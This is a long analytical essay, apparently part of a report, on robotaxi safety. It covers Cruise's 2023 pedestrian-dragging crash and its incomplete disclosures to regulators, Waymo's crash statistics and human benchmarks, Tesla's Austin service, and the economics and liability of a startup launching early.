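The city's complaints were mostly about problems that a collision rate doesn't measure. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's total later reached 74. Robotaxis drove through emergency tape, dragged downed power lines and stopped in large groups when they lost their data connection. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that the interference had hurt anyone, and the reports were not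 only about Cruise. Still, a car that stops in front of an ambulance may harm a patient without being counted in a crash comparison.

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the city's objections. A week later, a Cruise car with a green light drove into the path of a fire truck that was crossing the intersection with its siren on, and the crash injured a passenger. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then had Cruise halve its fleet, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated.

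### The crash on October 2

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets. She had entered the crosswalk against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise car stopped after hitting the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was dangerous because the software had lost track of her, though it is normally a safe response to a crash because it clears the road.

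Cruise had remote staff, but they didn't prevent the dragging. According to notes from Cruise's interviews, one remote worker saw the woman thrown onto the car and heard the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Fortune (2024) reports that an exhaustive internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what the remote team saw that evening. Even with a perfect view, the remote staff would have had only moments to intervene.

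In its later account, Cruise described the first impact as unavoidable. Koopman and Widen think a more defensive driver might have avoided it, but this is hard to settle without knowing how early the danger was visible. They have a much stronger case that the car shouldn't have moved again after the impact. A car that has just hit a pedestrian should stay still until its system has located that person, even if no one has seen a collision like this before.

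Cruise called this its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A startup could therefore test for years without encountering the same situation. But its engineers could ask what the car should do after hitting someone it can no longer see, then stage that situation with a dummy. Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month to change how their software responded after a collision.

### What Cruise told the regulators

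Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told officials. In January, Cruise (2024) released the report, which shows how it left some of its regulators with an incomplete account of the crash even though it had a full video.

On the night of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. News reports were wrongly blaming its car for the whole collision, and executives focused on correcting them. Just after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, not yet knowing that this was false.

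At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted news of the dragging in Cruise's crisis channel. The company's leaders had discussed it by morning, and more than 100 employees knew of it before that day's meetings with regulators. Cruise still didn't correct what it had told the press.

In those meetings, Cruise's representatives planned to play a full 45-second video and let officials ask about what they saw. In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video without the dragging, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel couldn't determine which video the DMV saw.

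Other evidence favors Cruise. The federal road safety regulator received the full video within hours, and Cruise discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

That conclusion deserves some caution because the law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed 88 current and former Cruise workers but none of the officials. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is more damaging than anything the firm had concluded. The firm also didn't assess whether the cars were safe.

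Luu, a commentator on the technology industry, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been, and that its conduct looked outrageous only by the standards of safety-critical industries. This may well be true, but putting driverless cars on public roads is safety-critical work, so those standards apply to Cruise.

### Penalties and closure

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Within months, Cruise replaced much of its leadership and laid off a large part of its staff. The Public Utilities Commission, which had approved the expansion in August, accused the company of covering up the severity of the crash, according to *GM's Mary Barra set on 'righting the ship' at Cruise* (Liedtke, 2023). According to Fortune (2024), Cruise faced a possible state fine of $1.5 million and offered to pay $75,000, and the Justice Department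 and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries.

Cruise settled with the state for $112,500 in June 2024. That September, it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports, and in November it agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve the criminal case over the false report. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

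### Whether Cruise launched too soon

Cruise's defenders can argue that its cars were never shown to be worse than human drivers. A human driver started the October crash, and the police considered that driver most at fault. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about one serious-injury crash in five million miles. If the October crash was Cruise's only such crash, its record was about the same as that of human drivers. On this reading, San Francisco lost a service about as safe as human driving, or safer, because executives handled the crash dishonestly.

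The record is compatible with that view but can't confirm it. One serious-injury crash in five million miles rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 0.95 per million miles, four and a half times the benchmark. Cruise's claim of fewer collisions overall is better supported, but it doesn't establish the rate of serious injuries, because a car can have fewer collisions than human drivers and still make an injury much worse, as this one did by moving after the crash.

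So the crash alone doesn't show that Cruise should never have launched, but the case against its rapid expansion is stronger. If cars encounter a situation like this once every five million miles, a fleet of 100 cars each driving 150 miles a day would take about 11 months to encounter one, and a fleet of 400 would take less than three. Growing faster doesn't make the flaw more likely to cause harm on any one trip, but it gives engineers and regulators less time to find the flaw before it hurts someone. The city had already given Cruise dozens of reasons to examine more closely how its cars behaved in unusual situations.

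Cruise lost its permit because of its conduct after the crash. That conduct matters to whether a company can launch with limited evidence, because Koopman and Wagner's positive trust balance depends on the company reporting problems honestly and responding to them. Regulators had let Cruise operate partly on that understanding. Once they couldn't trust its account of its worst crash, they had no good way to judge whether the next five million miles would be safe, even if the cars were as good as Cruise believed.

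## What the Waymo and Tesla fleets have shown since launch

When Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix on October 8, 2020, it had driven about 74,000 miles without a driver, far fewer than the more than five million Cruise had driven when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The launch looks like an obviously good decision now because Waymo has since built up the longest and best-documented safety record of any American operator, but nobody had that record in 2020.

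### What Waymo knew in October 2020

Waymo published its crash data and its method for judging readiness later that month, when members of the public were already taking rides (Waymo, *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations*, 2020). *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in the company's Phoenix service area, down to a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car. It covers 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, and 6.1 million miles with a safety driver in 2019.

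For each takeover by a safety driver, the researchers fed the car's recordings up to that moment into the same software version the car had been running and simulated where the car would have gone next. If its path crossed someone else's, they used a model of human reactions to estimate whether that person would have braked or swerved in time. In more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, the simulated car didn't touch anything.

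That left 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, and Schwall and colleagues expected none of them to cause severe injuries. Eight were violent enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and in each of these another driver had made a serious mistake, such as running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. In the only contact during the driverless miles, another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

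*New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*, a post on Brad Ideas, estimates that a good human driver would have had 40 to 60 contacts over 6.1 million miles, about six of them with injuries. Waymo's total is within that range, so the post's conclusion that Waymo was much better than a human depends on its view that Waymo was never at fault. That view is debatable, because in two of the simulated contacts the Waymo car moved sideways in front of a vehicle in the next lane, and in four it turned right across a vehicle that was trying to pass it.

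The 65,000 driverless miles provided almost no statistical evidence about safety. At 1.95 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current benchmark for Phoenix, an average human driver would cover that distance without an injury crash 88 percent of the time. To show that its cars' death rate was below the human rate, Waymo would have needed 275 million miles without a death, about 4,200 times as many as it had. Even the 6.1 million supervised miles were too few to judge the risk of serious injury, because average human drivers in Phoenix would cover that distance without a serious-injury crash about 54 percent of the time. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the distance was too short to draw meaningful conclusions about severe crashes.

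Waymo therefore had to rely on judgment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* shows that the company already weighed predicted collision rates and how well its cars obeyed traffic rules, as it still does for each software release.

Waymo limited the harm it could do if its judgment was wrong. Its driverless cars kept to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and didn't run in heavy rain or dust storms. In early 2020, before the public launch, it was giving at most about 200 driverless rides a week. It announced its millionth driverless mile only in early 2023 (Waymo, 2023), whereas the fleet now drives a million miles in about two days. Victor, Kusano and colleagues found no reported injuries over the first million miles in *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*.

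### The record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were other people's fault.

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
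|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

By the end of 2025, Waymo's total had reached 170 million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes was still 82 percent. The last 100 million of those miles must therefore have been about as safe as the earlier ones, even though Waymo was expanding quickly.

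### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The middle column depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds from police crash records and estimates of total driving in the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.

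The benchmark for injury crashes also includes an estimate of the crashes that nobody reports to the police, which is 32 percent of the total. Waymo in effect divides the number of reported crashes by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by almost half. Without this adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo does not adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way.

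Comparisons can also go wrong by counting crashes for one group and crashed vehicles for the other. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing the nation's crashes by its total miles and comparing the result with a robotaxi fleet's rate makes the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

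Waymo can't adjust for the higher rate of human crashes late at night, because it has no mileage data by time of day. The benchmark also covers all drivers, including drunk ones, and cars of every age. The age of the cars matters little here, though Koopman and Widen object that robotaxis benefit from being newer than most cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with the company, which found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than human drivers in recent models.

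A Waymo car has no driver to injure and is often empty, which lowers its injury count without making it drive any better. But this can't explain much of the reduction in injuries, because the car's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in crashes that deploy airbags is just as large.

### The Insurance Institute study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison, described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used the crash reports that companies filed with the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, they had 736 crashes with the automation engaged.

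Most of these were minor crashes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. The researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They counted every crash in which an airbag deployed, but usually not those in which someone complained of pain and then left. They counted 22 percent of the total, and 64 of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars.

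*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas. They had 81 percent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure. They also ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 percent less often, which is evidence against the idea that they cause many rear-end crashes by braking unpredictably.

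Other readers might have classified some of the crashes differently, but that is unlikely to change the main result. Human drivers would have had about 200 police-reportable crashes over the same distance. For Waymo's true rate to be that high, the researchers would have had to mistakenly dismiss about 136 of its reportable crashes.

The results for individual cities vary more.

| City | Injury crashes through June 2026, according to Waymo | Police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS |
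|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The Austin result means little because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024. It has since driven 21 million miles in the city. The gap in San Francisco is more interesting. IIHS counted many crashes without injuries, which Waymo's cars seem to avoid less well than more serious ones. It also used mileage for whole regions, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark toward the dense neighborhoods where its cars mostly drive and humans crash most. Both methods are defensible, but a claim about one city can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark.

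IIHS is independent of Waymo, but much of its data came from the company, which volunteered its mileage and wrote the descriptions of its own crashes. The other companies didn't disclose their mileage, so IIHS could count 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but couldn't calculate a crash rate for either. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

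### What the crash rates leave out

In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto the freeway just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, although Waymo hadn't approved that car for freeways. It stopped in the right lane on a stretch with no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

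Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records don't list vehicles that nobody hit. It also leaves out freeway driving. Both rules are reasonable, but together they exclude one of the most dangerous mistakes a Waymo car is known to have made.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes this crash and 77 others from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind, often at a red light or stop sign. In the crashes that Waymo's software may have contributed to, the car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Staying put was the wrong response,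 even though Cruise's crash had shown the danger of moving with a person under the car.

By November 2025, the Austin school district had recorded 19 cases that school year of Waymo cars illegally passing its stopped buses, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December, but the violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from January 12. A Waymo car stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing, then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while children were boarding.

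Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the Waymo car behaved no worse than the traffic around it. But the car had correctly stopped, and it passed the bus only after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. In 2020, Waymo had written that its system didn't need remote assistance for anything critical to safety. The incident doesn't affect the crash rate, because no child was in the way.

Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during the morning drop-off. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she ran into the road from between two vehicles in stopped traffic. The car was going 17 mph where the limit was 25, and she had only minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about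 14 mph.

That comparison seems to assume that a human driver would also have been going 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of parents dropping off children, and the limit was 15 mph 40 feet back. By a rough calculation, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance from 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. The software may well have reacted faster than any human could and still have been driving too fast. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

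Crash rates also leave out most of the harm from cars that block the road. San Francisco's fire department complained about such blockages in 2023, and many Waymo cars blocked the city's streets during a power outage in December 2025, until the company suspended service. In April 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped all over Wuhan at once, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

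### Whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths

A Texas law firm's review, *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo car caused any of them.

The first was a multivehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025, for which early reports did not blame the Waymo car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car that had slowed to turn into a parking lot, and a second car then struck him. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports Waymo's account that the car had detected him stepping into the road 150 feet ahead and had already slowed from 24 mph to 5. He hit its left rear side, and it stopped immediately.

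Only the first two fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. With two fatal crashes, we can be 95 percent confident only that the cars' fatal crash rate is below about 2.3 per 100 million miles, so on these numbers alone they could be twice as deadly as human drivers or many times safer.

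The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo car, while the national figure counts each death once, however many drivers were involved. A benchmark that counted the same way would probably be higher.

The best guess is still that Waymo's cars prevent deaths, since it would be surprising if they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths but no fewer deaths. However, the 95 percent figure is based on three crashes. Waymo's rates imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, so at least two of the three were probably the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe. The count is also still changing. On November 16, 2026, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*).

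### Tesla's path in Austin

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a company monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. By one estimate, its robotaxis drove only about 800,000 miles in their first eight months. Waymo drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in one year before its public launch there. Tesla also had experience from customers using its supervised driver-assistance system, but they drove in other conditions and with different software.

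Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March, according to Understanding AI. At that time, Tesla was still withholding its crash descriptions from the public.

By November 2026, Motorhead, a newsletter hostile to Tesla, had used the federal reports to count 43 robotaxi crashes through September, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without. There were three driverless crashes a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge and presents the crashes as growing faster than the miles driven.

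Tesla's mileage figures, however, suggest that its crash rate fell. Its cars had driven about 380,000 driverless miles by late July and nearly 2 million by the end of September. That works out to roughly 24 crashes per million miles in the first period and 9 in the second. The dates don't match exactly, but a difference of a week or so wouldn't reverse the trend. The more serious problem is that the mileage comes from Tesla, and nobody outside the company can check it or break it down by city and month.

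The injury count is also in dispute. Tesla's safety report lists no injuries in about 3.1 million miles up to October 18, but Motorhead found a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in the hospital. Either Tesla left the crash out without saying why or one of the two accounts is wrong. Adding one injury crash would not make Tesla's record look bad, since average human drivers would have one or none over that distance only about once in 800 tries. But if Tesla left out this crash, it may have left out others.

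Motorhead also found five crashes that happened while a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely, three of them after Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no crash of this kind in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. If remote employees drive some of the hardest stretches, Tesla's driverless miles include some human driving, and its published totals don't show how much.

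Raw federal crash counts can't show how safe each fleet is, because they don't account for mileage. By Reyes's count, Waymo's cars were in 1,200 of the 1,434 automated-driving crashes in NHTSA's file from June 2025 to July 2026. The main reason is that Waymo drives far more than its competitors, but the count alone makes it look like the most dangerous company in the country. When a company doesn't publish its mileage, people can't correct for this, and the company can look safe simply because its fleet is small.

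### Judging a launch by how it turned out

Waymo's record is weak evidence that the company was right to launch in 2020, because an unreasonable decision can still turn out well. Philosophers discuss this problem as moral luck, and psychologists as outcome bias. Even if Waymo's cars had been twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had a 78 percent chance of covering their first 65,000 driverless miles without an injury crash.

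A reasonable launch can also go badly. In the earlier pilot example, the good car had half the human rate of injury crashes, yet it had an 85 percent chance of at least one in its first million miles. The company would still owe the victim's family compensation, but the injury alone wouldn't show that the company should have waited.

Chance also affects how a single crash turns out. In San Francisco in 2023 and Dallas in 2026, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. Waymo deserves credit for its software in Dallas, which slowed the car early and then kept it still. But the man landed where he did by luck, and the situation would have been much harder for the software to handle if he had ended up under the front of the car.

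A company's results are evidence about its methods, especially when there are many results. Waymo's approach has led to low crash rates in five cities, which makes it more likely that its judgment in 2020 was sound. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Waymo has changed its software and methods since 2020, and people study its early decisions partly because it succeeded.

It is fairer to judge a company by what it knew, what it could easily have found out, and how many people it put at risk if it was wrong. By that standard, Waymo's launch was reasonable. The company had studied every takeover in 6.1 million miles, knew that it lacked evidence about severe crashes, and expanded so slowly that an unsafe car would have done limited harm. Uber's decisions to remove the second operator and suppress emergency braking would have been reckless even if its car had not killed Elaine Herzberg.

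Tesla's removal of its monitors in January 2026 is harder to judge. The low number of injuries since then is encouraging, but Tesla hasn't published the evidence it relied on, so outsiders can't tell how much reason it had to expect this result.

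## What a startup gains and loses by launching early

Tesla could have kept monitors in its robotaxis for another year without going bankrupt. Many startups couldn't afford the same delay, so the need to stay in business can give them a strong reason to launch a car that isn't safe enough.

### Running out of money

Starsky Robotics built trucks that drove themselves on highways while a remote driver watched. It raised $20.3 million in three years, while its competitor TuSimple raised about $298 million, according to FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*. Starsky's co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, thought investors gave the company no credit for its safety work, which he called "invisible." Investors expect founders to lie, he wrote, so they had no reason to believe that Starsky's test run with nobody aboard had carried only a one-in-a-million chance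 of a fatal accident. Trucks that could sometimes change lanes impressed them more, although making that feature reliable would take 10 to 1,000 times as much work. A $20 million funding round fell apart in November 2019, and Starsky closed the following March, according to Crowe (2020), *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*.

Embark Trucks had much more money and still ran out before its commercial launch. It received $314 million when it went public in November 2021, at a first-day valuation of $5 billion. By early 2023 it had laid off 70 percent of its staff. Its chief executive complained that financial markets "have turned their backs on pre-revenue companies," according to FreightWaves' *Embark Trucks laying off 70% of employees, winding down business*.

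Argo AI, a robotaxi developer with more than 2,000 employees, closed in October 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their support and it found no other investors. Naughton and Raymunt (2022) report in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* that Ford expected to wait more than five years for a return.

A company without revenue is clearly in danger when investors lose patience, but an earlier launch might not have saved any of these three. Starsky had already sent out a truck with no one in it, and a few paid rides wouldn't have changed Ford's five-year forecast.

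Companies with driverless vehicles on the road have raised money. Gatik, which runs driverless box trucks, raised $200 million in August 2026, bringing its total to about $500 million (Dina, 2026, *Gatik raises $200m for driverless trucks, led by QIA and Koch*). This fits the idea that investors reward a launch. But investors may instead prefer companies with better technology, which are also the ones able to launch.

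Launching also costs money, because the company has to buy cars, pay remote staff and often sell rides below cost. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports that Tesla was probably subsidizing its fares to gain a foothold. Even at Waymo's size, remote staff had to help stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides, according to Hubbard. A startup that launches to attract investors may therefore run out of money sooner if they don't invest.

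### Whether the first company keeps the city

Founders often argue that the first robotaxi company in a city will be hard to displace. Waymo does keep more of its riders than Uber or Lyft. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025*, based on credit card data, found that over 33 percent of Waymo's customers were still using it 13 quarters after their first ride, compared with 23 percent for Uber and 14 percent for Lyft.

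But those riders have not stopped using competitors. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with 9,493 who hadn't. Over a year, Uber trips fell by 13.8 percent among the Waymo riders and 13.2 percent among the others. The Waymo riders were unusually heavy users and chose to try the service, so the comparison can't show cause and effect. Still, if people keep using several apps, a second robotaxi company can reach them too.

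Zoox seems to have taken market share from Waymo as it expanded its service areas. Apptopia's *Waymo’s Robotaxi Lead Is Shrinking With Zoox Taking Share* (2026) counts the monthly users of three robotaxi apps. Between January and June 2026, Waymo's share of these users fell from 79 to 69 percent, while Zoox's rose from 15 to 25 percent. Tesla gained users when it launched in new cities in April, then lost more than a fifth of its active users in June.

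A late entrant can also reach riders through another company's app. *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you've never heard of* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Avride has provided more than 100,000 commercial rides in Dallas through Uber. *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the British startup Wayve is working with Uber to launch in London before Waymo. If Uber controls access to the passengers, it may get much of the benefit of being first.

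The best evidence against the first-mover argument comes from San Francisco. Cruise could charge for driverless rides there from June 2022, more than a year before Waymo could, but it no longer exists. According to Earnest Analytics, Waymo had only about 1 percent of the city's ride-hailing spending two years after its own launch, but over 14 percent by January 2025.

Permits may be harder for a rival to match than customer loyalty. In August 2026, California let Waymo charge for rides across 18 counties, and Waymo was still the state's only paid robotaxi service, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). But Waymo had driven well over 200 million driverless miles by then, so its position seems to result more from its long record than from an early start.

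### Data and staff

A driverless service can reveal faults that earlier testing missed. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, then stopped them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. But a company may not be able to fix a fault quickly after finding it. Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, and on November 5 three of its cars drove into a closed work area on US 101, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

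There is less evidence that an early launch helps a startup recruit. Engineers who take part of their pay in shares presumably want signs that the shares will be worth something, such as paying customers. When Argo closed, many of its employees could move to Ford or Volkswagen, so a startup that looks likely to fail has reason to worry about losing staff. But Cruise had a public service and still lost much of its staff after its crash.

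### What a severe crash costs

Uber gave up its self-driving unit less than three years after its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis 14 months after one dragged a pedestrian. Both operations had parent companies that could pay for a long recovery. Cruise cost General Motors $1.3 billion in 2024 while bringing in little revenue, according to Fortune (2024). A startup with eighteen months of cash and one product might not last long enough to get its permit back after a similar crash.

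Regulators can also stop a service when nobody is hurt. The work-zone incidents of November 2026 caused no collisions or injuries, but California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused its freeway rides everywhere. Waymo still had half a million trips a week on other roads, but a trucking startup barred from freeways would have almost no business left.

### An expected-value comparison

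Suppose a startup can launch now or test for another year. If it runs out of money or has a ruinous crash before it completes its first million driverless miles, it will be worth nothing. Otherwise, it will be worth $1 billion if it launched now and $900 million if it waited, because rivals will have taken some of its customers during the extra year. The chance that it runs out of money is 20 percent if it launches now and 40 percent if it waits.

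Suppose also that the car has the human rate of serious-injury crashes, 0.21 per million miles, and that half of these crashes would ruin the company. The chance of a ruinous crash in the first million miles is then 1 − e^(−0.105), or about 10 percent. If another year of testing halves this rate, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

launching now = 0.8 × 0.90 × $1 billion = $720 million

waiting = 0.6 × 0.95 × $900 million = $513 million

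The founder should launch on these figures, which are all invented. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $720 million | $513 million |
| The company loses no value by being late | $720 million | $570 million |
| Being late halves the company's value | $720 million | $285 million |
| A backer pays for the testing, so the chance of running out of money while waiting is 10% | $720 million | $770 million |
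| Running the service uses up cash, so the chance of running out of money after launching is 45% | $495 million | $513 million |
| The car has a hidden flaw that makes serious crashes five times as likely, and another year of testing would fix it | $473 million | $513 million |

Funding matters much more here than the first-mover advantage. Launching early is better even if launching late puts the startup at no disadvantage to its competitors, but waiting becomes better if the startup can lower its chance of running out of money while it waits to below about 16 percent. A founder who raises enough for an extra year of testing before promising a launch date may never have to choose between safety and the company's survival.

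The last row is the hardest for a founder to judge, because nobody knows about a hidden flaw in advance. With the other assumptions unchanged, the founder would do better by launching early if the chance of a ruinous crash were below about 36 percent.

### Where the founder's interest and the public's differ

That 36 percent doesn't factor in harm to the people the car might hit, and a startup close to bankruptcy would accept an even greater risk. If it had a 90 percent chance of running out of money while waiting, waiting would be worth only about $86 million, and launching would be worth more unless the chance of a ruinous crash was above 89 percent. The company would accept that risk because it had almost nothing left to lose, even though a crash would harm pedestrians as much as before.

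The startup also can't pay for very large harms, which makes it what lawyers and economists call "judgment-proof." Suppose a crash injures several people, causing them $60 million in losses, and the company has $15 million in cash and $5 million of insurance. It pays $20 million and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $40 million. Its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If the losses were $600 million, the company would still pay $20 million, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger harm rather than the smaller one.

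A crash can also hurt rivals if it makes passengers or regulators distrust all driverless cars. On the original assumptions, launching now is worth $207 million more to the founder than waiting, but it raises the chance of a ruinous crash from 3 to 10 percent. (A startup that waits has a 60 percent chance of lasting until launch and then a 5 percent chance of a ruinous crash, which gives the 3 percent.) If the company's value were a fair measure of its value to society, launching now would still be worthwhile unless a crash cost other people at least about $3 billion.

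But much of the startup's value may not be a gain to society. If most of its passengers would otherwise have taken a Waymo or an Uber, it mainly takes money that other companies would have earned. If only a twentieth of its value is a real gain, waiting would be better for society even if a crash cost others only about $150 million. Apptopia puts Waymo's valuation at $126 billion, so a drop of little more than a tenth of a percent in that valuation would be a loss of this size.

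A founder may instead be too cautious from society's point of view if launching brings large benefits to others that the startup doesn't profit from. For example, the startup earns nothing when a cyclist avoids injury because its car was safer than a human driver, or when a rival copies a good idea.

### Liability and insurance

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a company over a defective product. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm. This incentive is weak for a startup with too little money to pay damages. The threat of a lawsuit may also seem remote, because the startup can run out of money before the case ends. And the victim may struggle to prove that software trained on data had a defect.

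After the Cruise crash, General Motors paid the injured pedestrian a substantial settlement, according to Tech.co's *General Motors has Called Time on Cruise Self-Driving Robotaxis*. An independent startup might not have been able to afford it.

Insurance can make sure that victims get paid, if the policy is large enough, and it can make a dangerous company pay more. If the startup had to insure itself for $60 million against a ruinous crash, a fair premium for the first million miles would be about $6 million if it launched now, with a 10 percent risk of such a crash, and $3 million if it tested for another year first.

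The extra $3 million wouldn't deter a founder who expects to gain $207 million by launching. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company or insist on conditions such as a smaller fleet, which would probably have more effect than the premium. But before the startup launches, they have no claims from its driverless cars to study, whereas Swiss Re had Waymo's. An insurer also has no reason to care about losses above the policy's limit, and a company with full cover may become less careful if its premium doesn't depend on how it behaves.

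### How safe people want the cars to be

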